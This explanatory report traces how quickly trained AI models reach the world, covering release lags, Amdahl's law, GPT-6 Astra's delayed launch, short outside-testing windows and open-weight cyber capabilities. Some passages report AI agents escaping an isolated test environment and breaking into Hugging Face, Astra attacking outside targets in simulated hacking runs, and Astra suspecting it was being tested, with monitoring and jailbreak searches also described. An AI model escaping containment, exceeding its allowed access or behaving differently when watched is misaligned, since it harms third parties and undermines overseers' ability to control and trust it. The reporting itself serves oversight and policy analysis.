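# How quickly a newly trained AI model's capabilities reach the world

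## The steps between a trained model and its effects

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer sets these numbers in a training run, a long computation over huge amounts of text, images and other data, and the resulting weights determine what the model can do. They have no effect until someone runs them, gives them a task and acts on the result. There are usually several steps between the end of training and an effect that an outsider could notice, some taking days and some perhaps decades. Forecasts of what AI will do to jobs, science or security depend on these delays as much as on the pace of training, which is one reason people who agree about the models can disagree about their effects.

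### From weights to effects

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a leading system. The main training run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It uses a very large amount of compute, a term for computing capacity or the amount of calculation a job needs. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often the size of a short word or part of a word. During the run, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model's predictions are wrong. The result, called a "base model", has absorbed a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant.

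Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on selected examples, then reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. Human raters can judge the outputs, or a program can do so for tasks such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. This stage needs less compute than the main training run but a lot of human labour, and Bengio and colleagues report that it accounts for a growing share of recent improvement. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. A model therefore has no single moment at which it is "trained", so anyone measuring how long its capabilities take to reach the world has to state the starting point.

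Developers test models for safety as well as skill, and the results can change what they do next. In 2025 several companies added safeguards before releasing new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Developers often start using a model internally while such tests are still running. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI used internally for roughly six months before its public launch. The release lag is the time between when a model first works inside its developer and when the public can use it.

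Most of the leading companies keep their models' weights private and let customers use the models through an app or an API, which connects them to other companies' software. Others release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In either case, the public rarely uses a model on its own. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and links to other applications.

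Running a trained model to produce answers or actions is called inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but every answer takes more compute, so the total cost of inference grows with the number of users. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a computer, can use far more tokens on one job than a chatbot does on one question.

The next step is integration, which means fitting the model into an organisation's data, software, rules and jobs. *The Deployment Wall*, a 2026 study of AI in companies, draws on older research about how organisations take up technology. According to that research, most failures come after the decision to adopt, while people are trying to put the technology into practice, and a superior technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in a prepared organisation. The study uses this second finding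 to explain why firms with access to the same models get different results. Diffusion is the spread of the technology across people, firms and uses. One hospital can finish integrating a model when the technology has barely begun to spread through the health service.

The word "deployment" is confusing because writers use it for different steps. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, warn that "deployment is not diffusion", using "deployment" to mean putting a capability into a product that people can reach. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in firms, says that "adoption is only the beginning of deployment", using the word for all the reorganising that follows a purchase. "Release" is a safer term for the first meaning, and "integration" for the second.

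### Steps that overlap, and steps that some models skip

These steps usually happen in the order above, but they can overlap. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during late-stage training, according to company documentation quoted in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Developers also keep adjusting models after release, so post-training can continue alongside public use for months.

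Developers do not have to release a model publicly. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, but made it available only to a small set of cybersecurity partners. The company did not plan to sell the model generally because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Pistillo points out that a developer could keep a model inside the company for its entire life. Such a model may still have large effects if the developer uses it to build the next one.

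*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal and only 20% expected public release. The sample is small, and the question was about future models. One participant described a middle course, in which a company withholds its largest model and uses that model's outputs to train cheaper ones for sale. This technique, called distillation, makes much of a model's capability available without releasing the model itself.

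There are other shortcuts later in the process. Someone who asks a chatbot to redraft a letter doesn't need an integration project, and neither does a criminal working alone. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have to supply the inference, because users can run the model on their own chips. But someone always has to run a model for its abilities to have any direct effect.

### First use, majority use and outcomes

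People who ask how soon a capability will arrive may mean when someone first uses it, when most of those who could use it do, or when it affects outcomes such as economic output, deaths or crime. These dates can be far apart, and many arguments about AI arise because one person is talking about first use and another about outcomes.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between the existence of a capability, its operational deployment and the onset of societal transformation. They note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work until 2045 may both be right. Their historical example is electricity in American factories, where productivity across the sector rose two to four decades after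 the first adoption. They also doubt how far this example applies to AI, since a software company can give its users a new capability almost at once.

The date that matters, whether first use or wide adoption, depends on how many people have to act. A single attacker with a new way into a computer network can do harm on the day they first use it. When a national weather service adopts a model, its forecasts reach the whole country without anyone else adopting it. Output per worker across an economy changes only after a great many firms have changed what they do.

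Majority use is hard to measure. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, which people often cite as proof that AI spreads faster than any earlier technology. Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists who expect slow diffusion, respond that the figure includes curious people trying a much-discussed app, and that the total had apparently only doubled a year later. They add that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day. Their evidence on depth of use is better than their evidence on growth, because the slowdown after the first rush did not last. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more each week.

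A technology can have many users who each use it for only a few hours. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk for a World Bank conference, compared an estimate that 40% of American adults were using generative AI with another that it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5% of work hours. Both estimates are now old, but the gap between them still shows why user counts alone can mislead. The choice of denominator also matters, because "most who could use it" means programmers for a coding tool and hospitals for a program that reads scans.

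Outcomes usually come last and are the hardest to attribute. Firms may have to spend on training, software and new procedures before they gain anything, so measured productivity can stall or dip before it rises, which economists call the productivity J-curve. A real effect may also be too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in a national statistic. Narayanan pairs each stage with its own measurement: benchmarks (standard tests) for what a model can do, "uplift studies" for how much better people perform with a product than without it, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for later changes. It is therefore hard to judge majority use from a record benchmark score, or what models can do from flat productivity figures.

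### Delays and capacity limits

A step can hold things up by imposing a delay or a capacity limit. A delay is a fixed wait that lasts as long for one user as for a million. A capacity limit caps how much can happen at once.

Suppose 1,000 people need a blood test on the same morning, and the laboratory can start 100 tests a day, each of which takes two days. The last hundred samples go in after nine days, and their results come back after eleven. With a second laboratory of the same size, everyone has a result within six days. Even with a hundred laboratories, everyone still waits two days, because extra capacity removes the queue but doesn't make the test faster. Patients experience the queue and the test as one long delay, and accounts of AI confuse the two in the same way.

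Safety testing is mostly a delay, and the time it takes doesn't depend on how many customers are waiting. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. A developer can reduce a delay by starting the step earlier, running it alongside another step or skipping it. The supply of chips for inference is a capacity limit, which may force a developer to ration a model it has already released. Better software can relieve this limit by getting more answers out of the same chips. Money can also relieve it, but seldom at once, because chips, power equipment and buildings take time to enter service after they are ordered.

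AI research is often limited by the number of experiments that a fixed stock of chips can run at once, and by the time each experiment takes to finish. In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation, asked five researchers from leading AI companies to imagine each employee replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would provide 900 times as much mental work. The main finding, published in *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, was that compute for experiments would probably still hold progress back.

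### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, argued against the idea that engineers could get very fast machines just by wiring many processors together. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were for managing data, and that this housekeeping seemed to have to run in sequence. He thought special-purpose design might halve that share, but was most unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Even with unlimited processors for everything else, the housekeeping would limit the machine to about five to seven times its sequential speed.

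The paper has no equations, but later writers turned the argument into one. If a fraction *p* of the original time goes on work that becomes *s* times faster, and the rest stays as it was, then

total speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

However large *s* becomes, the speedup can never exceed 1 / (1 − *p*). The part that nobody has sped up limits the whole.

Suppose a project takes 100 days of wall-clock time, meaning the time that passes regardless of how many machines work in parallel. Writing code takes 60 of those days, and waiting for test results, approvals or deliveries takes the other 40.

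| Change | Coding (days) | Waiting (days) | Total (days) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 100 | 1 |
| Coding ten times faster | 6 | 40 | 46 | about 2.2 |
| Coding infinitely fast | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Coding ten times faster, waiting halved | 6 | 20 | 26 | about 3.8 |

If a project takes 60 days of coding and 40 days of waiting, making the coding ten times faster cuts the total to 46 days. Making the coding instant would save only six more days, while halving the wait would save 20. Waiting grows from 40% of the original project to 87% of what remains after the tenfold speedup, so as coding gets faster, each day of waiting removed shortens the remaining project by a larger proportion.

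Outside computing, the slow steps are often institutional. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists hiring, visas, peer review, legal agreements between universities, and approvals for access to protected genetic data, and finds that AI currently improves almost none of them.

Amdahl's law assumes that the steps happen one after another. If the coding and the waiting in the example could fully overlap, the project would take 60 days to begin with, and tenfold faster coding would cut it to 40. The law also assumes a fixed amount of waiting, although better judgement can reduce it. *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI research, acknowledges that an excellent choice of experiments could partly make up for slow ones. If the 40 days of waiting were four experiments of ten days each, a researcher who needed only two of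 them would save 20 days without making any experiment faster.

The size of the job can also change. Justin Rattner of Intel, in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, pointed out that the sequential share can become negligible in bigger problems. A team that codes ten times faster could take on a program ten times as large and still finish in 100 days, if the waiting time stayed the same. It would produce far more, but its work would still take at least 40 days to reach a user.

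Amdahl granted that engineers had got past one bottleneck after another. The central disagreement is whether the same will happen with AI. Narayanan expects the transformative effects to take decades, because organisations, laws and habits change slowly. Others expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software and progress accelerates without additional chips. They expect the resulting systems to be capable enough to overcome the delays. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the limits lie outside the AI systems, so redesigning the software cannot remove them, though they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

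## GPT-6 Astra and the wait between training and release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable public model, on 3 September 2026. Its staff had been using a version of Astra for at least 33 days, and the model had probably been working in some form for more than six weeks. During the wait, OpenAI shut down part of its training system, stopped some training for two weeks, and decided that Astra's hacking ability called for stricter security even inside the company. It announced most of this within days or weeks, so Astra's release lag is fairly well documented except for its start date.

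### Astra's path to release

The earliest firm date for internal use is 1 August, when OpenAI announced that "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" had solved ten long-open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted the announcement and noted that each solution cost less than $2,000 in tokens. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), OpenAI also posted a 249-page collection of manuscripts and computer-checkable versions of the proofs. Staff must have started before 1 August, because they had to choose the problems, run the model and prepare the manuscripts and proofs.

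How much earlier can only be inferred. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how AI is changing the company's own research, gives compute figures for reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training. OpenAI wrote that this compute fell "a further 59.2 percent" for Astra-class models after 7 August. The word "further" implies an earlier fall, most likely after a shutdown on 20 July. If so, Astra was already attempting tasks in training before that date.

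The same report charts what OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents. In a September post, Willison (2026) pointed to a steep rise that begins in late July and guessed that this was when employees gained access to Astra. The guess is reasonable, but researchers' use of agents had been increasing all year. OpenAI also introduced a period of restricted internal use before making Astra widely available to staff as a coding agent, so employees may not all have gained access at once.

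Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that in July, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Four other services were also hacked, according to Fortune (2026). Astra took no part in the attack but was affected by it. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the "container service" that its training depended on. Containers are sealed-off environments in which a model can run code. OpenAI then restored the service with many more restrictions.

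OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that this included some of Astra's training. OpenAI has not given the exact dates of the pause. If the pause began with the shutdown, it ended around 3 August, and OpenAI announced Astra's proofs during it. The pause would not have prevented OpenAI from using the versions of Astra it already had.

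A second problem arose on the night of 6 August, when OpenAI concluded from tests run over the previous few days that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in Astra. Critical is the level above High in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

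A significant number of these jobs were still on hold on 18 August, as was the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, and released the model two days later. The run that was on hold longest was for future versions of Astra, so part of the delay will affect models that the public has not yet seen.

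Even the release happened in stages. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations had access on the first day. Paying ChatGPT users, API customers and two cloud services were to follow "over the coming days". Employees on a company's Enterprise account had to wait until an administrator switched the model on.

### Where the compute went

OpenAI published figures on how it used its chips after restricting Astra. In the week after 7 August, compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while compute for other model classes rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

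These percentages imply that total compute fell by about 2%, while the share held by Astra-class models dropped from roughly a quarter to a tenth. Suppose Astra-class models had 100 units of compute before the restrictions. They lost 59.2, and the other classes gained 85% of that, or about 50. Since this gain was a 17.2% rise, the other classes must have started with about 293 units. The total therefore fell from 393 units to 384.

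The July shutdown closed a service that all the training relied on, and OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows. The August rules applied to one class of model, and researchers found other uses for the chips. A safety rule aimed at a single model can therefore delay that model for weeks without much reducing the company's overall research.

The chips stayed almost as busy, but the replacement work was probably worth less to the researchers, who had presumably given the chips to Astra because they expected to learn most from it. The 59.2% fall also started from an unusually low level, because most of the Astra-class compute between 20 July and 6 August went on testing the new safety and security measures. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed, and don't show how much later the next model will arrive.

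### What fills the wait

Part of the wait goes to finishing the model. After training was complete, OpenAI built two of its tests of Astra's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. It published results from one of them on 1 September, so training of the released version must have ended in August or earlier. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI published with the model, says that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined a "near-final" version. OpenAI may therefore still have been making small changes during outside testing.

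The tests themselves can be quick. When OpenAI's security experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it took 29 hours to break into a version without some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to break into the official release. An attack on an operating system took less than 12 hours. OpenAI also ran an automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. One part of that search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100 chip, which would take 20 hours on 10,000 such chips.

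Machines cannot yet shorten the response to a bad result so easily. The jailbreak search found new attacks, which OpenAI had to block and then test again. After the Hugging Face incident, its engineers reviewed the paused research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the changes, including stronger isolation for any job that runs model-written code and tighter control of internet connections. The company admitted to "great cost and delays to frontier research".

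OpenAI should not have to repeat some of this work, since the next model can train in the environment it hardened for Astra, but other burdens will recur. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system, which checks models for unauthorised behaviour during training and testing, adds about 20% to the inference compute of the work it monitors. When the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

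OpenAI now also requires a new Astra model to pass alignment tests before employees can use it widely, a rule it introduced after the July incident. A release lag measured from first internal use does not include this kind of delay.

Product work seems to have added little to the wait, because it ran alongside the other work. Fortune reported that work on customer-facing products continued during the training pause. OpenAI launched Astra with a faster version of the software that lets the model operate a computer, and the coding company Cognition built Astra into its agent on launch day. Cognition and several other customers had clearly tried Astra before the public could.

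Commercial timing is the hardest component to measure. A developer may hold a model back until it has enough chips to serve it, or hurry because a rival is about to launch, and it has little reason to disclose either. OpenAI never published its original planned release date for Astra, but it acknowledged delaying parts of the model's development and release for "several weeks", a large part of the documented 33-day wait. Without the cyber finding, Astra might well have come out in August.

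Other developers might not have paused. According to Axios, Anthropic's position in August was that its guardrails prevented the kinds of misbehaviour that could require such a pause. Two companies with equally capable models could therefore take quite different amounts of time to release them, depending on which risks each believes it has under control.

### How long outside testers get

Developers often give independent organisations access to a model shortly before launch. This access is brief, and most system cards don't give its length. The list below draws on OpenAI's system card for Astra and on miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, an AI-assisted compilation that quotes system cards and testers' reports. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies, and SecureBio is a nonprofit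 that studies biological risks.

| Model | Release | Tester | Stated window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days (METR: three weeks) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
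| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls at least 20 business days (four working weeks) for evaluation "appropriate for most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". No window in the table is that long. GPT-5 came closest. METR received a first version of the model exactly four weeks before release, but its evaluation took three weeks. The Code's standard covers evaluation in general, so a developer could meet it with its own longer tests even when outsiders get only a few days.

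Eleven rows are too few to establish a trend. The windows look shorter in 2026 than in 2025, but the longest were all METR's, and the 2026 entries are for other testers doing different work. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, also doesn't fit a simple decline. Outside testers worked on various versions of it for about two and a half months before launch, although nobody has published how long each tester had.

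Giving testers 20 business days with Astra would have been difficult. On 7 August OpenAI wrote that it "will work with" government agencies and safety organisations to test the model's capabilities. Astra launched on 3 September, and there are only 20 weekdays between those dates, counting both, so a tester would have had to start on 7 August and finish on launch day.

Short testing windows limit what evaluators can establish. Apollo found little misbehaviour in Astra, but the model's written reasoning showed suspicion that it was being tested in 41% of samples at one setting and 51% at a higher one. Apollo concluded that, given this suspicion and the limited time, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. It had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because designing suitable experiments would have taken too long.

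UK AISI also had limited time with Astra and could not complete its tests of how well the model evades monitoring while acting as an agent. In another test, it gave the model difficult hacking exercises in a simulated setting. When the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. An explicit ban cut this to 2 in 500. When OpenAI released the model, UK AISI was still investigating whether Astra behaved this way only because it had noticed that the setting was simulated.

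### From GPT-4 to Astra

Astra's wait was much shorter than GPT-4's and about as long as the documented part of GPT-5's.

| Model | Earliest dated sign of a working model | Public release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022: OpenAI starts recruiting outside testers | March 2023 | about 7 months |
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025: METR receives a version | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
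| GPT-6 Astra | 1 August 2026: OpenAI announces the ten proofs | 3 September 2026 | 33 days |

These intervals start from different events. Seven months may slightly overstate the wait for GPT-4, because a company can recruit testers before it has anything ready to show them, although Delaney and colleagues' figure of roughly six months of internal use is close to it. OpenAI's staff almost certainly had GPT-5 before METR did, so 28 days is a minimum, as is Astra's 33. The lag has fallen since GPT-4 unless OpenAI held GPT-5 for about five months before showing it to METR. OpenAI could have done that without outsiders knowing, but a real fall from around half a year to a month or two is more likely.

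The pace of releases also suggests that the wait is usually shorter than six months. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Astra in September. If each model had waited six months, OpenAI would usually have finished training the next one before launching it. However, some of these releases may have been only further post-training of an existing base model.

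Safety work in 2026 has lengthened the wait between training and release, so far by weeks and mainly for the strongest models. On 22 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper relatives of Astra. Because it rated their cyber ability as High rather than Critical, it could reuse the safeguards it had built for the GPT-5.6 models.

### Models that stay inside

Only released models have a release lag, so every comparison based on these lags is biased. Suppose a company finishes two models on the same day, releases the weaker one after five weeks and keeps the stronger one for a year. The published lag would be five weeks, even though the public would wait a year for the stronger model. Some models are never released. An OpenAI model that the company had not publicly named played a key part in the Hugging Face attack, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has since deactivated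 it.

Selected cybersecurity partners got Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing, 42 days after Anthropic first used it internally. Everyone else had no release date, while Anthropic's own staff kept using the model. Willison noted that in late July Anthropic published weaknesses in cryptography that it had found by spending $100,000 on Mythos Preview tokens. *Sam Altman Eats His Words on Cyber Access*, a brief news commentary by Clauday, reports that by the end of April OpenAI had also restricted access to a cyber product of its own, having earlier criticised Anthropic for doing so.

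OpenAI released Astra but held back some of its capabilities. The standard version completed 2.4% of test requests for working demonstrations of how to exploit a software flaw. With the looser settings of Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders, the model completed 92%. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen access over the following weeks. So one model can have a release lag of about a month for writing spreadsheets and a longer one for testing exploits, unless a rival releases an equally capable model first.

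By November, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released, according to *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources. The sources described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

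The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a small minority of two large workforces. Worried people are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the central claim in the replies Mills reported. OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company had already delayed the main training run of a recent model to improve security.

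If these accounts are right, the lag for released models may stay at a month or two while the gap between the best internal model and the best public one grows. Outsiders can't check this directly, because developers rarely announce when a main training run ends or when staff first use the result. Developers also need not disclose a model they decide to keep, though they sometimes reveal one by publishing its work. Mills describes one option in which companies keep their strongest models internal and customers benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. Something like this is already happening in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician has presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, using a research version of Claude that the company has not released.

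## Cyber capabilities: from restricted models to attackers

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, attackers might still have been able to get similar hacking ability from another company or from an open-weight model. By the end of August, both sources offered it, at least for finding flaws. Britain's cybersecurity agency later reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, although the attacks it described did not require a model as capable as Mythos.

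### What withholding a model buys

Withholding a model gains time only until another developer offers an equally capable one. On 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the first model nearly as capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines test results into a single score for cyber ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Mythos Preview a score of 165 and GPT-5.5 a score of 162. OpenAI could still monitor customers, block requests and close accounts, because it ran GPT-5.5 on servers it controlled.

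The developer of an open-weight model gives up those controls permanently. In June the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which the US government's testers at CAISI judged probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". On 26 June, Uren (2026) prematurely argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had closed the gap.

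Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer in mid-August. It about matched Anthropic's newer restricted model, Mythos 5, at finding known flaws, scoring 84.5% on the CyberGym test against 83.8% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. It was well behind at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78% for Mythos 5.

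Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. The company released the weights after two weeks of testing with them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's lasting requirement that organisations register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

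Nearly five months passed between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute describes such a gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare. Mozilla, one of those defenders, fixed 423 Firefox security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to company figures in CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. A company that keeps a model entirely to itself may delay attackers just as long, but outside defenders can't use the model to prepare.

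### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. If a closed model reaches a certain score in January and an open-weight model first reaches it in May, the lag is four months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026, up from three months in Epoch's October 2025 study. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

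Scores for individual models are imprecise. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158, with a range of 155 to 166, which is wider than the gap Epoch is trying to measure. The average gap is more certain, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch gave six leading models realistic tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even on well-defined tasks.

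Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag for cyber ability alone was six to seven months in October. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on this measure, scored 160. That places it between GPT-5.4, which scored 157 and came out in early March, and GPT-5.5, which came out in late April. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

The estimated lag also depends on the end date. Six to seven months is consistent with counting from those spring releases to mid-October. Counting only to Z.ai's release of the weights, around the end of August, gives roughly four to six months from the same scores. A lag measured to the current date grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, then drops.

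AISI compared release dates and found that open-weight models released up to June 2026 lagged by four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and they contain no active defenders.

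Lyptus Research separately estimated that open-weight models lag by 5.7 months in cyber capabilities, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. The estimates agree fairly well after accounting for the dates each one uses to count the lag, so Epoch's October figure is not good evidence that open-weight models have started to fall further behind.

Attackers who wait also pay less. At advertised prices, one long run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker who can try many targets may care more about price than about having the latest model.

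All these comparisons use published closed models, so the true gap is larger than the measured one. According to a summary by Tech Jack Solutions, Epoch's own analysis includes the caveat that companies' unpublished models could push the real lag beyond four months. If a company uses a model internally for five weeks before releasing it, the lag is five weeks longer. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview on 24 February, and in mid-October, almost eight months later, no open-weight model had reached its cyber score.

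### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of cyber training

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to limit the hacking ability of a strong open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. It launched the model on 23 October and, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), made the weights public on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that removing the material reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

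So Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. Much of hacking is ordinary programming skill applied to someone else's software, which is probably why removing the obvious material had a limited effect. Z.ai likewise said that GLM-5.3's cyber ability emerged during post-training. Someone with the weights, suitable data and enough compute could also try to train the missing skill back in. Removing the material probably makes misuse somewhat harder, but judging by these scores, it would not delay the spread of the ability by a whole model generation.

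### Polls, breach reports and warnings

Attackers were using AI agents before any of these models existed. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) dates the first large espionage campaign run almost entirely by AI to autumn 2025, when Anthropic reported it. Axios reported that in August 2026 researchers at the security company Dream found that someone had used open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Attackers' use of AI agents was therefore well established by late summer, but the resulting harm is harder to judge because the evidence comes from very different sources.

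*US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* (Edelman) compares two polls by Epoch and the polling company Ipsos. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) covers a November statement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The Japanese figures below come from Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), and the American warning comes from Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

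| Evidence | What it covers | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch/Ipsos polls | Incidents experienced by US adults | June and September | No detectable rise |
| NCSC | AI-assisted attacks on organisations | Since September | "A marked rise" |
| Japan's privacy regulator | Reported breaches by unauthorised access | First 16 days of October | 830 reports, against fewer than 200 a month in spring |
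| FBI, 5 December | AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure worldwide | Since at least October | Warning to operators |

These can all be true. The second poll was in September, so it could not capture anything that happened in October or November. Its respondents were also individuals, while the other evidence is mostly about organisations. People whose data is stolen from a hospital or shop may not find out for months, if ever.

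Polls can also miss a moderate rise. Suppose each poll had 1,000 respondents, and 10% reported an incident in June. The September figure would have to reach almost 13% for the rise to be statistically significant, so a one-fifth increase in the number of victims could go undetected. The polls are still reasonable evidence against a sudden, very large increase in harm to the American public by September.

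The Japanese reports arrived at about eight times the spring rate, an increase that is unlikely to be random variation. But the count includes breaches that didn't involve AI, and although many are thought to have involved it, nobody has published a reliable share. The 830 reports may also represent fewer than 830 attacks, because a breach at one supplier could lead hundreds of its customers to file separate reports. The FBI's warning is about targeting and doesn't include a count of successful attacks to compare with the polls.

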